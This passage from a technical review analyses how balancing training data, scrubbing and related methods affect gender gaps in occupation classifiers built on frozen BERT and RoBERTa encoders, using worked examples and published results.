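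The share does not have to be one half, as long as it is the same in every occupation. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the weights p(y)p(g)/p(y,g), which give every class the overall share of each group. They prove that once the label and the attribute are independent, the best predictor uses only the task evidence. Its average loss also stays the same if the correlation between label and attribute later changes. For occupations and gender, their theorem would require the following:

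- Occupation and gender are correlated, but neither causes the other.
- Occupation affects the biography only through task evidence that can be recovered from the text and does not itself depend on gender.
- The training data contain both women and men in every occupation.

Makar and colleagues state the result for two classes and a binary attribute, but the cancellation in Bayes' rule works for any number of occupations.

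An ordinary model's scores can also be corrected directly. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the input reveals the attribute, subtracting log p(y,g) from the ordinary scores maximizes average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute, with each combination counting equally. This removes both the base-rate term and the gender term. Subtracting only log p(g|y) would remove the effect of the gender mix and keep the base rates. Direct correction requires the gender of each new person, or an estimate of it, whereas balanced training requires gender only for the training data.

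These results all describe the best possible predictor, which a model trained on limited data may not reach. Makar and colleagues warn that reweighting alone gives high variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can have a large influence. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model is flexible enough to separate the training classes completely, ordinary training tends to leave the same margin around common and rare groups. The rare groups need a larger margin, and reweighting does little to provide it. This is probably less of a concern for a linear layer on frozen vectors, which still makes many errors, than for a fine-tuned network.

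### A constructed example with nurses and surgeons

The numbers in this example are invented. Two occupations, nurse and surgeon, are equally common. Women make up 87% of the nurses, and men make up 90% of the surgeons. Each biography has an evidence score, the log-likelihood ratio for "surgeon". A score of zero means that the text is equally likely for either occupation, and positive scores favour "surgeon". Within each occupation, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and women and men have the same distribution. The mean is +4.5 for surgeons and −4.5 for nurses.

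The representation contains both the evidence score and the person's gender. An ordinary layer predicts "surgeon" when the score plus the gender term is above zero. For a woman, the gender term is log(0.10/0.87) = −2.16, so her score has to be above 2.16. For a man it is log(0.90/0.13) = +1.93, so any score above −1.93 is enough. A layer trained on gender-balanced data uses a threshold of zero for both.

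| | Ordinary layer | Balanced layer |
|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons classified correctly | 78% | 93% |
| Male surgeons classified correctly | 98% | 93% |
| Female nurses classified correctly | 99% | 93% |
| Male nurses classified correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Accuracy with the original gender mix | 96% | 93% |
| Accuracy on gender-balanced data | 89% | 93% |

The ordinary layer has a TPR gap of −20 points for surgeons and +18 points for nurses. The balanced layer has no gap, although it receives the same representations and a probe could still predict gender from them perfectly. If gender is coded as +1 for men and −1 for women, its weight is 2.05 in the ordinary layer and zero in the balanced layer.

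The layer learns this weight on gender during training. Suppose there are 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons, and the layer starts out using only the evidence score. Its probabilities of "surgeon" for all 970 women add up to about 176, but only 100 of the women are surgeons. The usual loss is at its minimum only when these totals match, so training lowers the surgeon score for women until they do. When the examples are reweighted to balance the data, the predicted and actual totals already match, so minimizing the loss doesn't require any weight on gender.

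In this example, balancing lowers accuracy on data with the original gender mix. Among the 1,000 surgeons, the ordinary layer correctly identifies 78 of the 100 women and 886 of the 900 men, while the balanced layer correctly identifies 93 women and 840 men. That is 15 more women but 46 fewer men. On gender-balanced data, the same change raises accuracy. Whether debiasing appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends on the test data. Orgad and colleagues balance their test set by gender within each occupation, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues keep the original mix.

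The size of the gap depends on how clear the evidence of occupation is, as well as on the weight given to gender. Suppose a better encoder produced clearer evidence, with means of ±12.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The ordinary layer would give gender the same weight as before, but it would correctly classify 98.1% of the female surgeons and 99.8% of the male ones, because few biographies would be close enough to the boundary for gender to change the result. This may help explain why De-Arteaga and colleagues found classifiers that used gender-related words even for occupations with almost no gap.

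The argument also applies when the model can only guess the person's gender, as it must after scrubbing. Suppose the guess is right 68% of the time, about as often as the best gender classifier De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on scrubbed biographies. An ordinary layer would then identify 92% of the female surgeons and 94% of the male ones. Balanced training would remove the weight on the guess too. The real gaps after scrubbing are often larger than two points, perhaps because some biographies still make gender obvious, or because women's and men's biographies also differ in their task evidence.

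### Giving the classifier gender directly

If the layer's training determines whether gender information causes bias, then the effect of adding more gender information should depend on the training data. Han and colleagues tested this with a classifier that takes the person's group as an extra input and has a separate component for each group. For Bias in Bios, they placed this classifier on top of frozen BERT vectors.

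| Training | RMS gap, occupations by gender | RMS gap, tweet sentiment by race |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.0 | 31.0 |
| Original data, group as input | 19.2 | 65.2 |
| Balanced data | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| Balanced data, group as input | 9.2 | 13.8 |

With the original training data, giving the classifier the person's group increased the gap in both tasks, and more than doubled it for tweets. With balanced training, the same information reduced the gap for tweets and made little difference for occupations, where the half-point change was within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that gender information does not have a fixed effect on bias. However, the comparison does not isolate the last layer, because the classifier is a small network whose hidden layers can also transform the BERT vectors.

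### When women and men in the same occupation write differently

Balancing the data by reweighting people removes the gender term but doesn't change their biographies. If the biographies of female and male surgeons contain different evidence, p(s|y,g) still depends on g.

Suppose the female surgeons' scores in the constructed example average 3 instead of 4.5, perhaps because they write less about operations, and everything else stays the same. The most accurate classifier on gender-balanced data now uses a threshold of −0.75 for women and zero for men. It identifies 89% of the female surgeons and 93% of the male ones, so a 4-point gap remains. It uses gender again, this time to allow for the weaker evidence in women's biographies.

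Removing gender information would make the gap larger, because this classifier would then have to use one threshold for everyone. With the most accurate single threshold, about −0.4, it would correctly identify 87% of the female surgeons and 95% of the male ones. Han and colleagues argue for a similar reason that models should take demographic differences in language into account. Removing gender information helps only if it also removes the differences in the task evidence.

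Many differences between women's and men's writing would not leave a gap after balanced training. If women mention a husband more often than men do, but equally often in every occupation, the word "husband" signals only gender, and balanced training removes its weight. A gap can survive when a difference affects how clearly the text points to the occupation. The gender classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues do not distinguish between these two kinds of difference. Neither does *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026), which reports that classifiers can recover gender from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymization and gender-neutral wording.

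The best-known evidence that balancing can fail comes from images. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to recognise objects and activities in photographs of people. They measured how accurately a second network, the attacker, could predict the person's gender from the model's outputs. They then measured how accurately it could do so from the correct labels, after adding random errors to match the model's accuracy. They call the difference "bias amplification". For activities, balancing women and men within each label reduced the attacker's accuracy on the unaltered correct labels from 68.3% to 54.0%, close to chance. Its accuracy on the model's outputs fell only from 76.9% to 74.8%, and bias amplification rose slightly, from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

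They suggest that the models rely on features that nobody has labelled and that therefore remain unbalanced. For example, children may often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A model that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set contains equal numbers of women and men who cook. In the terms used here, the children are part of the task evidence, and their frequency depends on gender.

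This result is weaker evidence about occupation classifiers than the paper's title suggests. The attacker received the model's full scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores can reveal gender through small differences that never change a prediction, so high leakage does not imply a large TPR gap. Wang and colleagues also trained the whole network. Balancing cut their activity training set from 24,301 images to 14,684, which made the model less accurate. Their experiment does show that balancing the data does not guarantee outputs without gender information.

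Correcting differences in the evidence term requires changing the text or the encoder. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) give the adversary the correct occupation as well as the representation, so that training pushes the representations towards independence from gender within each occupation. They tested this on Bias in Bios, using four groups that combined gender and economic status. Allowing up to 5% loss of accuracy, they raised the fairness score (100 minus the gap) from 62.0 with ordinary adversarial training to 63.7. The scores varied by more than two points between runs, so the improvement may be due to chance.

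## What a balanced linear layer does on an unchanged encoder

If the classification layer relies on gender because its training data is unbalanced, then balancing the data should shrink the TPR gaps even when the encoder is unchanged. Orgad and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training linear layers on vectors from an unmodified RoBERTa. Balanced training cut the sum of the TPR gaps by about half and some other measures of bias by more than 80%. This was a side experiment in a paper mainly about fine-tuned models, but it gives more direct evidence than the rest of the paper of what the classification layer contributes.

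### How the experiment isolates the classification layer

The encoder was the base version of RoBERTa, as its developers released it. RoBERTa adds a special marker to the start of every text, and classifiers commonly use the final vector for this marker as a summary of the text. Orgad and colleagues ran the first 128 tokens of each biography through the model and trained a linear layer on the resulting marker vectors. They trained each linear layer for 300 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set.

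They compared ordinary training with subsampling, oversampling and scrubbing. Subsampling discards biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until women and men are equal in number, while oversampling repeats biographies of the less common gender. For scrubbing, they kept the original gender mix. They ran each version with five random seeds, which also determined how the biographies were split into training (65%), validation (10%) and test (25%) data.

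A given biography has the same vector under ordinary and subsampled training, so any difference between the two models' predictions comes from the weights of the classification layer. Scrubbing is a less clean comparison because it changes the text, and therefore the vectors, even though the encoder's weights stay the same.

Subsampling also shrinks the training set and changes its mix of occupations. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists the number of women and men in each occupation for a training set of 257,478 biographies. Subsampling that set would leave about 192,000, or 75%. Only 366 of 2,567 dietitians would remain, while professors would grow from 30% to 36% of the data. Either change could have affected the gaps. The loss of data is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, though, because oversampling, which discards nothing, reduced the sum of the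 TPR gaps by a similar amount.

The gender-balanced test set that Orgad and colleagues use makes little difference to the TPR gaps, because each true positive rate is calculated within one gender, but it greatly affects some of the other measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) evaluated the same fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on the original test mix and on a subsampled one. The sum of the TPR gaps was 2.35 on the first and 2.38 on the second, but separation fell from 2.27 to 0.35 and sufficiency rose from 1.94 to 9.15. Separation and sufficiency results on balanced test data may therefore not carry over to a population with the original gender mix.

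### How much of the bias disappears

The table gives averages over the five runs. For every measure except accuracy, zero means no measured bias. An occupation's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people outside the occupation whom the model assigns to it, and its precision is the share of people assigned to it who belong there. Both gaps are again differences between women and men.

| Measure | Ordinary | Subsampled | Change | Scrubbed | Change |
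|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, sum | 3.088 | 1.621 | −48% | 3.154 | +2% |
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.839 | 0.158 | −81% | 0.814 | −3% |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.087 | 0.027 | −69% | 0.112 | +29% |
| Precision gap, sum | 3.811 | 1.551 | −59% | 3.907 | +3% |
| Independence | 0.014 | 0.000 | over −95% | 0.022 | +57% |
| Separation | 0.336 | 0.203 | −40% | 0.432 | +29% |
| Sufficiency | 12.019 | 1.478 | −88% | 13.798 | +15% |
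| Accuracy | 82.4% | 83.1% | +0.7 points | 80.7% | −1.7 points |

The published figures for two of these rows are inconsistent. Orgad and colleagues give the sufficiency figure after subsampling as 0.31 in their main text, but as 1.478 in the full table in their appendix. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists a standard deviation of 0.394 for this figure and the value is close to the 1.218 they found when they fine-tuned the whole model on subsampled data. Using 0.31 would raise the reduction from 88% to 97%. The precision figures come from the conference version of the paper. The preprint has sums of 0.017 and 0.010 instead, which would mean an average gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point per occupation. That is hard to reconcile with TPR gaps that average 11 points.

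How much bias the new layer removes depends on the measure. The average TPR gap per occupation fell from 11.0 points to 5.8, so a woman in a male-dominated occupation could still face a noticeable disadvantage. But the remaining gaps had little to do with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation between the two fell from 0.839 under ordinary training (standard deviation 0.011 between runs) to 0.158 after subsampling (standard deviation 0.156). With 28 occupations, a correlation of 0.2 in either direction could easily arise by chance even if there were no real gaps.

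This pattern is expected if balancing removes the gender term but leaves other causes of gaps in place. Independence fell almost to zero because women and men in the balanced test set have the same occupations in the same proportions, so a classifier without a gender term should predict each occupation about equally often for both. Separation, which compares women and men within each occupation, improved least, and its 40% fall overstates the change. Orgad and colleagues measure separation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of small differences between two distributions, so a 40% fall in the divergence corresponds to a fall of only about 22% in the differences themselves.

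The sum of the TPR gaps fell by 1.467, more than seven times its standard deviation under ordinary training, which is far too much to be due to the random seeds. It ended up almost as low as the 1.598 that Orgad and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning the entire model on subsampled data. They nevertheless call the debiasing of the frozen model "superficial", because the representations still contain as much gender information as before. The word describes where the change took place, but the change in errors is still real for the people the model classifies.

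Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, even though the subsampled layer had about a quarter less training data. But the balanced test set favours this layer, and the test set's mix of occupations also matches that of the subsampled training data, so the result is weak evidence that balancing doesn't reduce accuracy. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) evaluated balanced training on test data with the original gender mix and found that accuracy fell slightly, from 81.0% to 80.1%.

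Their experiment is also a useful check on the main finding because the setup was different. They used frozen vectors from BERT instead of RoBERTa, balanced the data by reweighting instead of subsampling, and trained a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units instead of a single linear layer. The RMS gap fell from 16.4 points to 7.1, a reduction of 57%. In both studies, training the classifier on balanced data removed roughly half of the TPR gap, by either summary, without changing the encoder.

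### Why scrubbing did not help

On the frozen encoder, scrubbing did not help by most measures. The TPR gaps summed to 3.154, compared with 3.088 for ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. The FPR gap, separation and accuracy all got worse.

To find out why, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to predict gender from the representations. It was right 90.7% of the time for the original biographies and still 68.8% for the scrubbed ones. They then looked for the words responsible by training a simple classifier to predict gender from the words in the scrubbed biographies, deleting the ten most informative words for each gender, and repeating the process. Words that predicted women included "children", "family" and "nurse", and words that predicted men included "chief", "computer" and "sports". "Husband" was also on the women's list, although scrubbing was supposed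 to delete it, so the scrubbing may have been incomplete.

Many of these words reflect occupations. For example, a biography that mentions software is more likely to describe a man. Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the search on nurses alone. Words such as "midwife", "book" and "faculty" were associated with women, and "emergency", "forces" and "mental" with men. Some of these probably refer to specialisms within nursing, so a developer could not delete them without losing information about what the person does.

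Orgad and colleagues say subsampling works better than scrubbing because it removes the correlation between gender and occupation. The signs of gender remain, but they no longer help the classifier predict occupation. Scrubbing tries to remove the signs but keeps the correlation, so a classifier can learn it from whatever signs are left.

The explanation is sound but doesn't fully account for the result. A probe accuracy of 68.8% is much lower than 90.7%, so scrubbing should at least have reduced the gaps. Scrubbing did reduce them for the classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained in 2019, and the sum of the TPR gaps fell from 2.39 to 2.02 when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies. Something about the frozen-encoder set-up must have cancelled the benefit.

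Scrubbing may have failed here because the test biographies still contained names and pronouns. Orgad and colleagues describe scrubbing as a change to the training data. If they left the test data alone, the layer was trained on vectors with a weak gender signal and tested on vectors with a strong one, which it would not have learned to ignore. Scrubbing may also have failed because the blanks it left made the text unlike anything in RoBERTa's original training data. A frozen encoder can't adapt to such text as a fine-tuned one can, which would also explain the drop in accuracy. This result is therefore not good evidence that scrubbing fails in general.

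### How much of the remaining gap is chance

After subsampling, the true positive rate (TPR) gaps still added up to 1.621, or an average of 5.8 percentage points per occupation. Part of this remainder comes from measuring TPRs on small groups of people, so the encoder doesn't account for all of it, even though the classification layer was trained on balanced data.

Suppose that a classifier is completely fair, with a true positive rate of t for both women and men, and that the test set contains n women and n men from an occupation. The share of women classified correctly will differ a little from t by chance, and so will the share of men. Each share has a variance of t(1 − t)/n, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of

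√(2t(1 − t)/n)

The sum uses absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard deviation. With t = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard deviation is √(0.32/100) = 0.057, so a perfectly fair classifier would have an average absolute gap of 0.80 × 0.057 = 0.045, or 4.5 points, in an occupation of this size.

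Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects many common summaries of how a model's performance varies across multiple groups, such as ages or languages. Sampling noise makes every summary they examined too high on average, especially when the groups are small. On a standard dataset for predicting income, true positive rates seemed to differ clearly by race and age under the usual method, but after correcting for the noise, the researchers could no longer rule out that there were no differences.

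Noise increases the sum of absolute gaps in every run, so averaging five runs reduces the random scatter between them but does not remove this increase. The small standard deviation of 0.088 after subsampling shows only that the five sums were similar.

The size of the effect depends on how many people the test set contains. Eshuijs and colleagues list the number of women and men in each occupation for the whole dataset. In a balanced test set, the number of people of each gender is about a quarter of the smaller group. The table below assumes a true positive rate of 0.8 and no real gap.

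| Occupation | Women in test set (and equally many men) | Expected absolute gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 13,300 | 0.4 points |
| Physician | 4,700 | 0.7 points |
| Surgeon | 490 | 2.0 points |
| Nurse | 430 | 2.2 points |
| Dietitian | 72 | 5.3 points |
| Rapper | 34 | 7.7 points |
| Average of all 28 occupations | | 2.8 points |

Over all 28 occupations, the expected gaps add up to about 0.79. Nearly half of this comes from six occupations with fewer than 100 people of each gender in the test set: dietitians, paralegals, yoga teachers, DJs, interior designers and rappers. Together they make up only 3% of the biographies.

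Noise inflates small gaps much more than large ones. With 100 women and 100 men, a true gap of zero appears as 4.5 points on average, but a true gap of 20 points still appears as about 20. Subtracting 0.79 from 1.621 therefore removes too much and gives only a lower limit on the true total. If the assumptions hold, the true gaps after subsampling add up to between 0.83 and 1.62. A lower true positive rate in the small occupations would increase the noise and reduce the lower limit further.

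By the same reasoning, noise probably inflated the ordinary layer's sum by less, because its gaps were larger. Balanced training therefore likely reduced the true sum by more than the measured 48%.

### What else remains

Most of the gap that remained after balanced training in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment was real, not noise. This is easier to show with the RMS gap, because the average squared gap is the true average plus the average sampling variance, which Lum and colleagues recommend subtracting. For Eshuijs and colleagues' test data, again with a true positive rate of 0.8, the noise is equivalent to an RMS gap of 3.3 points. Removing it lowers the RMS gap from 16.4 points to 16.1 before balanced training, and from 7.1 to 6.3 after it.

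They also repeated the test on the eight occupations with at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test set, where noise contributes only about one point. Balanced training reduced the RMS gap from 8.3 points to 2.4. This suggests that the balanced layer treats women and men fairly similarly when it has plenty of data. But these occupations are also an easier case, because women make up between a third and two-thirds of each, so there was less imbalance to correct.

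Small occupations also have little training data. Based on the counts in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, a subsampled training set would contain 88 female and 88 male rappers, from which the layer must learn 768 weights and one bias term. The weights will partly reflect chance patterns in those 176 biographies, and some of these patterns will favour one gender. The resulting errors come from the classification layer, even though it was trained on balanced data.

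If the remaining gap came from gender information that the layer still used, removing that information from the vectors should narrow it. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this by applying mean projection to the BERT vectors before balanced training. The gap was 7.4 points, compared with 7.1 without the projection. When they instead gave the classifier each person's gender as an extra input, the gap was 7.2. Both differences from 7.1 are smaller than the variation between runs. Mean projection removes only differences in the average vectors, so the layer may still use gender information encoded in a more complex form.

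A remaining possible explanation is that RoBERTa's vectors contain clearer evidence of occupation for one gender than the other. For example, they might make midwifery easier to recognise as nursing than emergency care. This could be because the biographies themselves describe the occupation more clearly for one gender, or because the encoder loses more of the relevant detail for the other. An experiment with a frozen encoder and a single linear layer cannot distinguish between these two causes.

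## Ways of debiasing the classification layer and what they cost

One way to train a fairer classification layer is to discard biographies until each occupation has as many women as men. A developer can also balance the dataset as a whole, give every occupation the same weight, repeat or reweight biographies instead of discarding them, or average the vectors of women and men. Some of these methods barely reduce the TPR gap, and those that reduce it more usually lower accuracy or leave less data to train on.

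### Three ways to balance the training data

Han and colleagues, who proposed the gender-balanced loss, compared three kinds of balance on frozen BERT vectors. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a biography because this gave better accuracy and a smaller gap than the marker vector alone. Their classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 300 units. They tested it on a random quarter of the dataset, keeping the original mix of genders and occupations.

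Each kind of balancing multiplies a biography's loss by a weight. Here n is the number of training biographies, n(g) the number about people of gender g, n(y) the number about people in occupation y, and n(y,g) the number about people of gender g in occupation y.

- Overall balance uses the weight n / (2 · n(g)), so women and men count equally in the dataset as a whole.
- Within-occupation balance is the gender-balanced loss, with the weight n(y) / (2 · n(y,g)).
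- Joint balance uses n / (56 · n(y,g)), so all 56 combinations of occupation and gender count equally.

Subsampling can reach the same three targets by discarding biographies. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Balance | Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Overall | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
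| Overall | Subsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Within occupation | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Within occupation | Subsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint | Subsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Overall balance had almost no effect. Han and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which is already fairly balanced. Women make up about 46% of it, so each woman gets a weight of 1.08 and each man 0.93. But overall balance would do little even in a very uneven dataset, because its weights depend only on gender. For a given woman, they multiply the probability of every occupation by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If the classifier can infer gender from the vector, the best predictor therefore does not change. The classifier still learns that most surgeons are men, because that remains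 true in the reweighted data.

Joint balance with reweighting gave the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. It removes both the gender term and the base-rate term from the classifier's scores. According to *KINDER* (2026), a paper on erasing protected attributes from representations, Bias in Bios has 84 times as many professors, the largest occupation, as rappers, the smallest. Suppose a biography's wording is twice as common among rappers as among professors. In the original population, the person is still 42 times as likely to be a professor as a rapper, but a classifier trained with joint balance predicts "rapper".

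The same change probably explains part of the smaller gap. Joint balance raises the scores of rare occupations, so the classifier correctly classifies more of their members. If it correctly classifies nearly all the women and nearly all the men in an occupation, the gap between them must be small. Such improvements in rare occupations lower the RMS gap, while accuracy depends heavily on how well the classifier handles professors.

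Han and colleagues ranked the methods by their distance from an ideal point that combines the best accuracy with the smallest gap. Within-occupation subsampling did best, with a distance of 0.043. Joint reweighting scored 0.092, hardly better than ordinary training at 0.093. This ranking gives a point of accuracy roughly the same weight as a point of gap, so a recruiter who cared more about equal treatment could reasonably prefer joint balance.

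Removing gender information from the representations did not give a better trade-off between the gap and accuracy in this setup. INLP reduced the gap to 6.7 points, but accuracy fell to 70.5%. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 81.1% but left a gap of 12.7 points. Combining INLP with subsampling gave a gap of 5.9 points and an accuracy of 73.2%. These comparisons may understate how well INLP can perform, since Han and colleagues acknowledge that it gave better results in later experiments with more tuning.

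### Why accuracy fell here but rose with RoBERTa

Within-occupation subsampling lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in this experiment, but raised it by 0.7 points when Orgad and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen RoBERTa. One reason is that Han and colleagues kept the original gender mix in their test data, while Orgad and colleagues used a balanced test set. As in the example of nurses and surgeons, the original mix favours a classifier that uses gender, and a balanced set favours one that ignores it.

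The other reason is that balancing removed most of the data. Subsampling each occupation separately would keep about 192,000 of the 257,000 training biographies, but Han and colleagues kept only 37,000, probably because they also preserved each occupation's share of the data. Balancing leaves only 14.3% of the dietitians, the smallest fraction for any occupation. Keeping the same mix of occupations would therefore mean cutting every other occupation to 14.3% of its original size, even professors, who were already nearly balanced. This would leave about 36,700 biographies, which matches the published figure.

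The jointly balanced set is small because the smallest of the 56 groups, female rappers, has only 88 biographies in the training data. Cutting every group to 88 leaves 4,928 biographies, less than 2% of the original set. With so little data, accuracy fell to 66.1%, and the gap was larger than with joint reweighting.

The experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues helps estimate how much each factor contributed to the 2.9-point loss. They reweighted the full training set, tested on the original gender mix and found a loss of 0.9 points. If ignoring gender caused about the same loss here, the other two points came mostly from discarding data. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks and training settings.

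### Subsampling or reweighting

In theory, subsampling and reweighting should lead to the same classifier. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved this for joint balance, with any loss and any number of classes and groups. Let π(y,g) be a group's share of the data and L(y,g) its average loss. With two genders and 28 occupations, the reweighted loss is

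Σ π(y,g) · [1 / (56 · π(y,g))] · L(y,g) = Σ L(y,g) / 56, with the sums over all 56 groups

The shares cancel, leaving the average loss on a dataset with equally sized groups. They also cancel when the data is balanced within each occupation, provided that subsampling preserves the mix of occupations.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With limited data, reweighting should have an advantage because it discards no examples. For a layer with p inputs and a squared-error loss, Welfert and colleagues showed that the squared error in the learned weights shrinks roughly like p/n under reweighting and p/n(min) under subsampling, where n(min) is the size of the smallest group. These rates leave out constants that matter here. Under joint reweighting, each female rapper has a weight of about 52, but the layer still has only 88 biographies of female rappers to learn from.

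In experiments on images, neither subsampling nor reweighting was consistently better. Welfert and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier and measured the error rate in the group where it was highest. For recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute, this error was 56.7% with ordinary training, 19.3% with subsampling and 21.7% with reweighting. For classifying coloured digits, it was 9.1%, 7.0% and 5.4% respectively.

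The results of Han and colleagues for within-occupation balance are therefore surprising. Reweighting used seven times as much data as subsampling, yet it was 3.7 points less accurate and left a gap 4.2 points larger. Poor training settings are a possible cause. For reweighting on Bias in Bios, Han and colleagues list a learning rate 100 times lower than for ordinary training, and they may have chosen it for joint balance rather than within-occupation balance. Eshuijs and colleagues achieved a gap of 7.1 points with 80.1% accuracy by reweighting, which is a good reason not to conclude from this comparison that subsampling is better in general.

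Equal numbers may not always be the best target either. Han and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on predicting the sentiment of tweets. In the original training data, 80% of the tweets with each sentiment came from the group stereotypically associated with it. Subsampling to reduce this share to 50% gave a gap of 23.2 points, while reducing it to 40% gave a gap of 11.8 points with almost the same accuracy. They picked 40% because it did best on the test data, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. They did not try this on occupations.

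### A classifier that takes gender as an input

Han and colleagues call their classifier that takes gender as an input "gated". Besides the separate components for women and men, it has a shared one that processes every BERT vector. If E(shared), E(women) and E(men) are these components and C is the final part of the classifier, the prediction for a woman with vector x is

C(E(shared)(x), E(women)(x))

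For a man, E(men) replaces E(women). The shared component can learn what women's and men's biographies have in common, and the other two can learn how women and men describe the same occupation differently.

The classifier that takes gender as an input had a gap of 19.2 points without balancing and 9.2 points with within-occupation subsampling. Its accuracy was 82.4% without balancing and 79.4% with subsampling, almost exactly the same as when gender was not an input.

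The gated design also allows a correction after training. A developer can average the outputs of E(women) and E(men) for everyone instead of giving the classifier each person's real gender. This reduced the unbalanced model's gap from 19.2 points to 11.6, with an accuracy of 80.8%. It required no retraining and no gender labels for the people being classified. Relative to ordinary training, averaging lost about half as much accuracy as balanced subsampling did and reduced the gap by about 70% as much. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from E(shared), which can still use gender information in the BERT vector.

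Han and colleagues then tried averaging with unequal weights, using each person's real gender and choosing the weights that gave the smallest gap on separate development data. This lowered the gap only slightly further, to 11.1 points. It also requires treating women and men differently when making predictions, which may be illegal in hiring. Romanov and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law can restrict the use of protected attributes even when the purpose is to reduce bias.

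### Oversampling

Oversampling worked very differently on the frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa that Orgad and colleagues tested:

| Measure | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, oversampled | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, sum | 3.088 | 1.545 | 2.391 | 2.145 |
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.839 | 0.443 | 0.763 | 0.729 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
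| Compression | 10.1 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 8.5 |

On the frozen encoder, oversampling halved the sum of the gaps, reducing it slightly more than subsampling did. With fine-tuning, oversampling reduced the sum by only 10%, while gender became much easier to extract from the representations. Subsampling reduced the sum by a third in the fine-tuned model.

Orgad and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that seeing the same examples from an underrepresented group many times may encourage the model to learn correlations. Memorisation is one possible mechanism. Oversampling would show the model each of the 88 female rappers' biographies about nine times in every pass through the data, and RoBERTa is large enough to memorise them. Once it classifies them confidently, they contribute little to the loss, and repeating them no longer offsets the larger number of men. A linear layer has much less capacity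 to memorise.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which studies models that recognise hair colour in photographs or toxic comments online. Earlier work had found that repeating or upweighting examples of a rare class while training the whole network could seriously harm accuracy in the worst-off group. Hill and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer avoided this problem because the representations stayed fixed. Their experiments balanced classes rather than genders, so they support the general idea but not the specific explanation for occupations. Neither memorisation nor their result explains why compression doubled.

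Even on the frozen encoder, oversampling left a correlation of 0.443 between the gaps and the share of women, compared with 0.158 after subsampling. Overfitting may also explain this difference. With oversampling, the layer is trained on many different male rappers but only a few female rappers, whose examples are repeated, so it may learn patterns specific to those women. Subsampling leaves equal numbers of different women and men, so any overfitting should affect both about equally.

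Oversampling also changes the mix of occupations. It enlarges each occupation to twice the size of its larger gender group, so the most unbalanced occupations grow most. Dietitians would make up about 1.5% of the oversampled training data, nearly eight times their 0.2% share of the subsampled test set. Because the layer learns how common each occupation is from its training data, this mismatch probably contributed to the 0.9-point loss in accuracy.

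*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on the Bias in Bios dataset, oversampling improved fairness more than the other methods it compared, while reweighting the loss kept performance most stable.

### Averaging the representations of women and men

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, left the balance of the data alone and changed the vectors on which they trained the classification layer. They asked whether a model could become fairer if only its top layers changed and the encoder stayed biased. Their method works as follows:

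1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way, then freeze the encoder.
2. Take a person with vector z₁ and find another person with the same label but a different protected attribute, whose vector is z₂.
3. Average the two vectors, z = (z₁ + z₂)/2, and the original model's predicted probabilities for the two people, p = (p₁ + p₂)/2.
4. Train the top layers to predict p from z.
5. Add a penalty if the prediction changes when the mixture moves from equal parts towards one of the two people.

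At prediction time, the model uses each person's ordinary vector.

Suppose gender adds a vector u to men's representations and subtracts it from women's. Averaging the representations of a woman and a man with the same label then cancels u and keeps what the two have in common, including much of the evidence for the label. The top layers therefore can't use gender to predict the label during this training. But if gender never varies in the training data, training also does little to remove any weight that the original layers gave it.

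The penalty in the last step provides that pressure. For a linear layer with weights w, moving from an equal mixture to λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂ changes the score by

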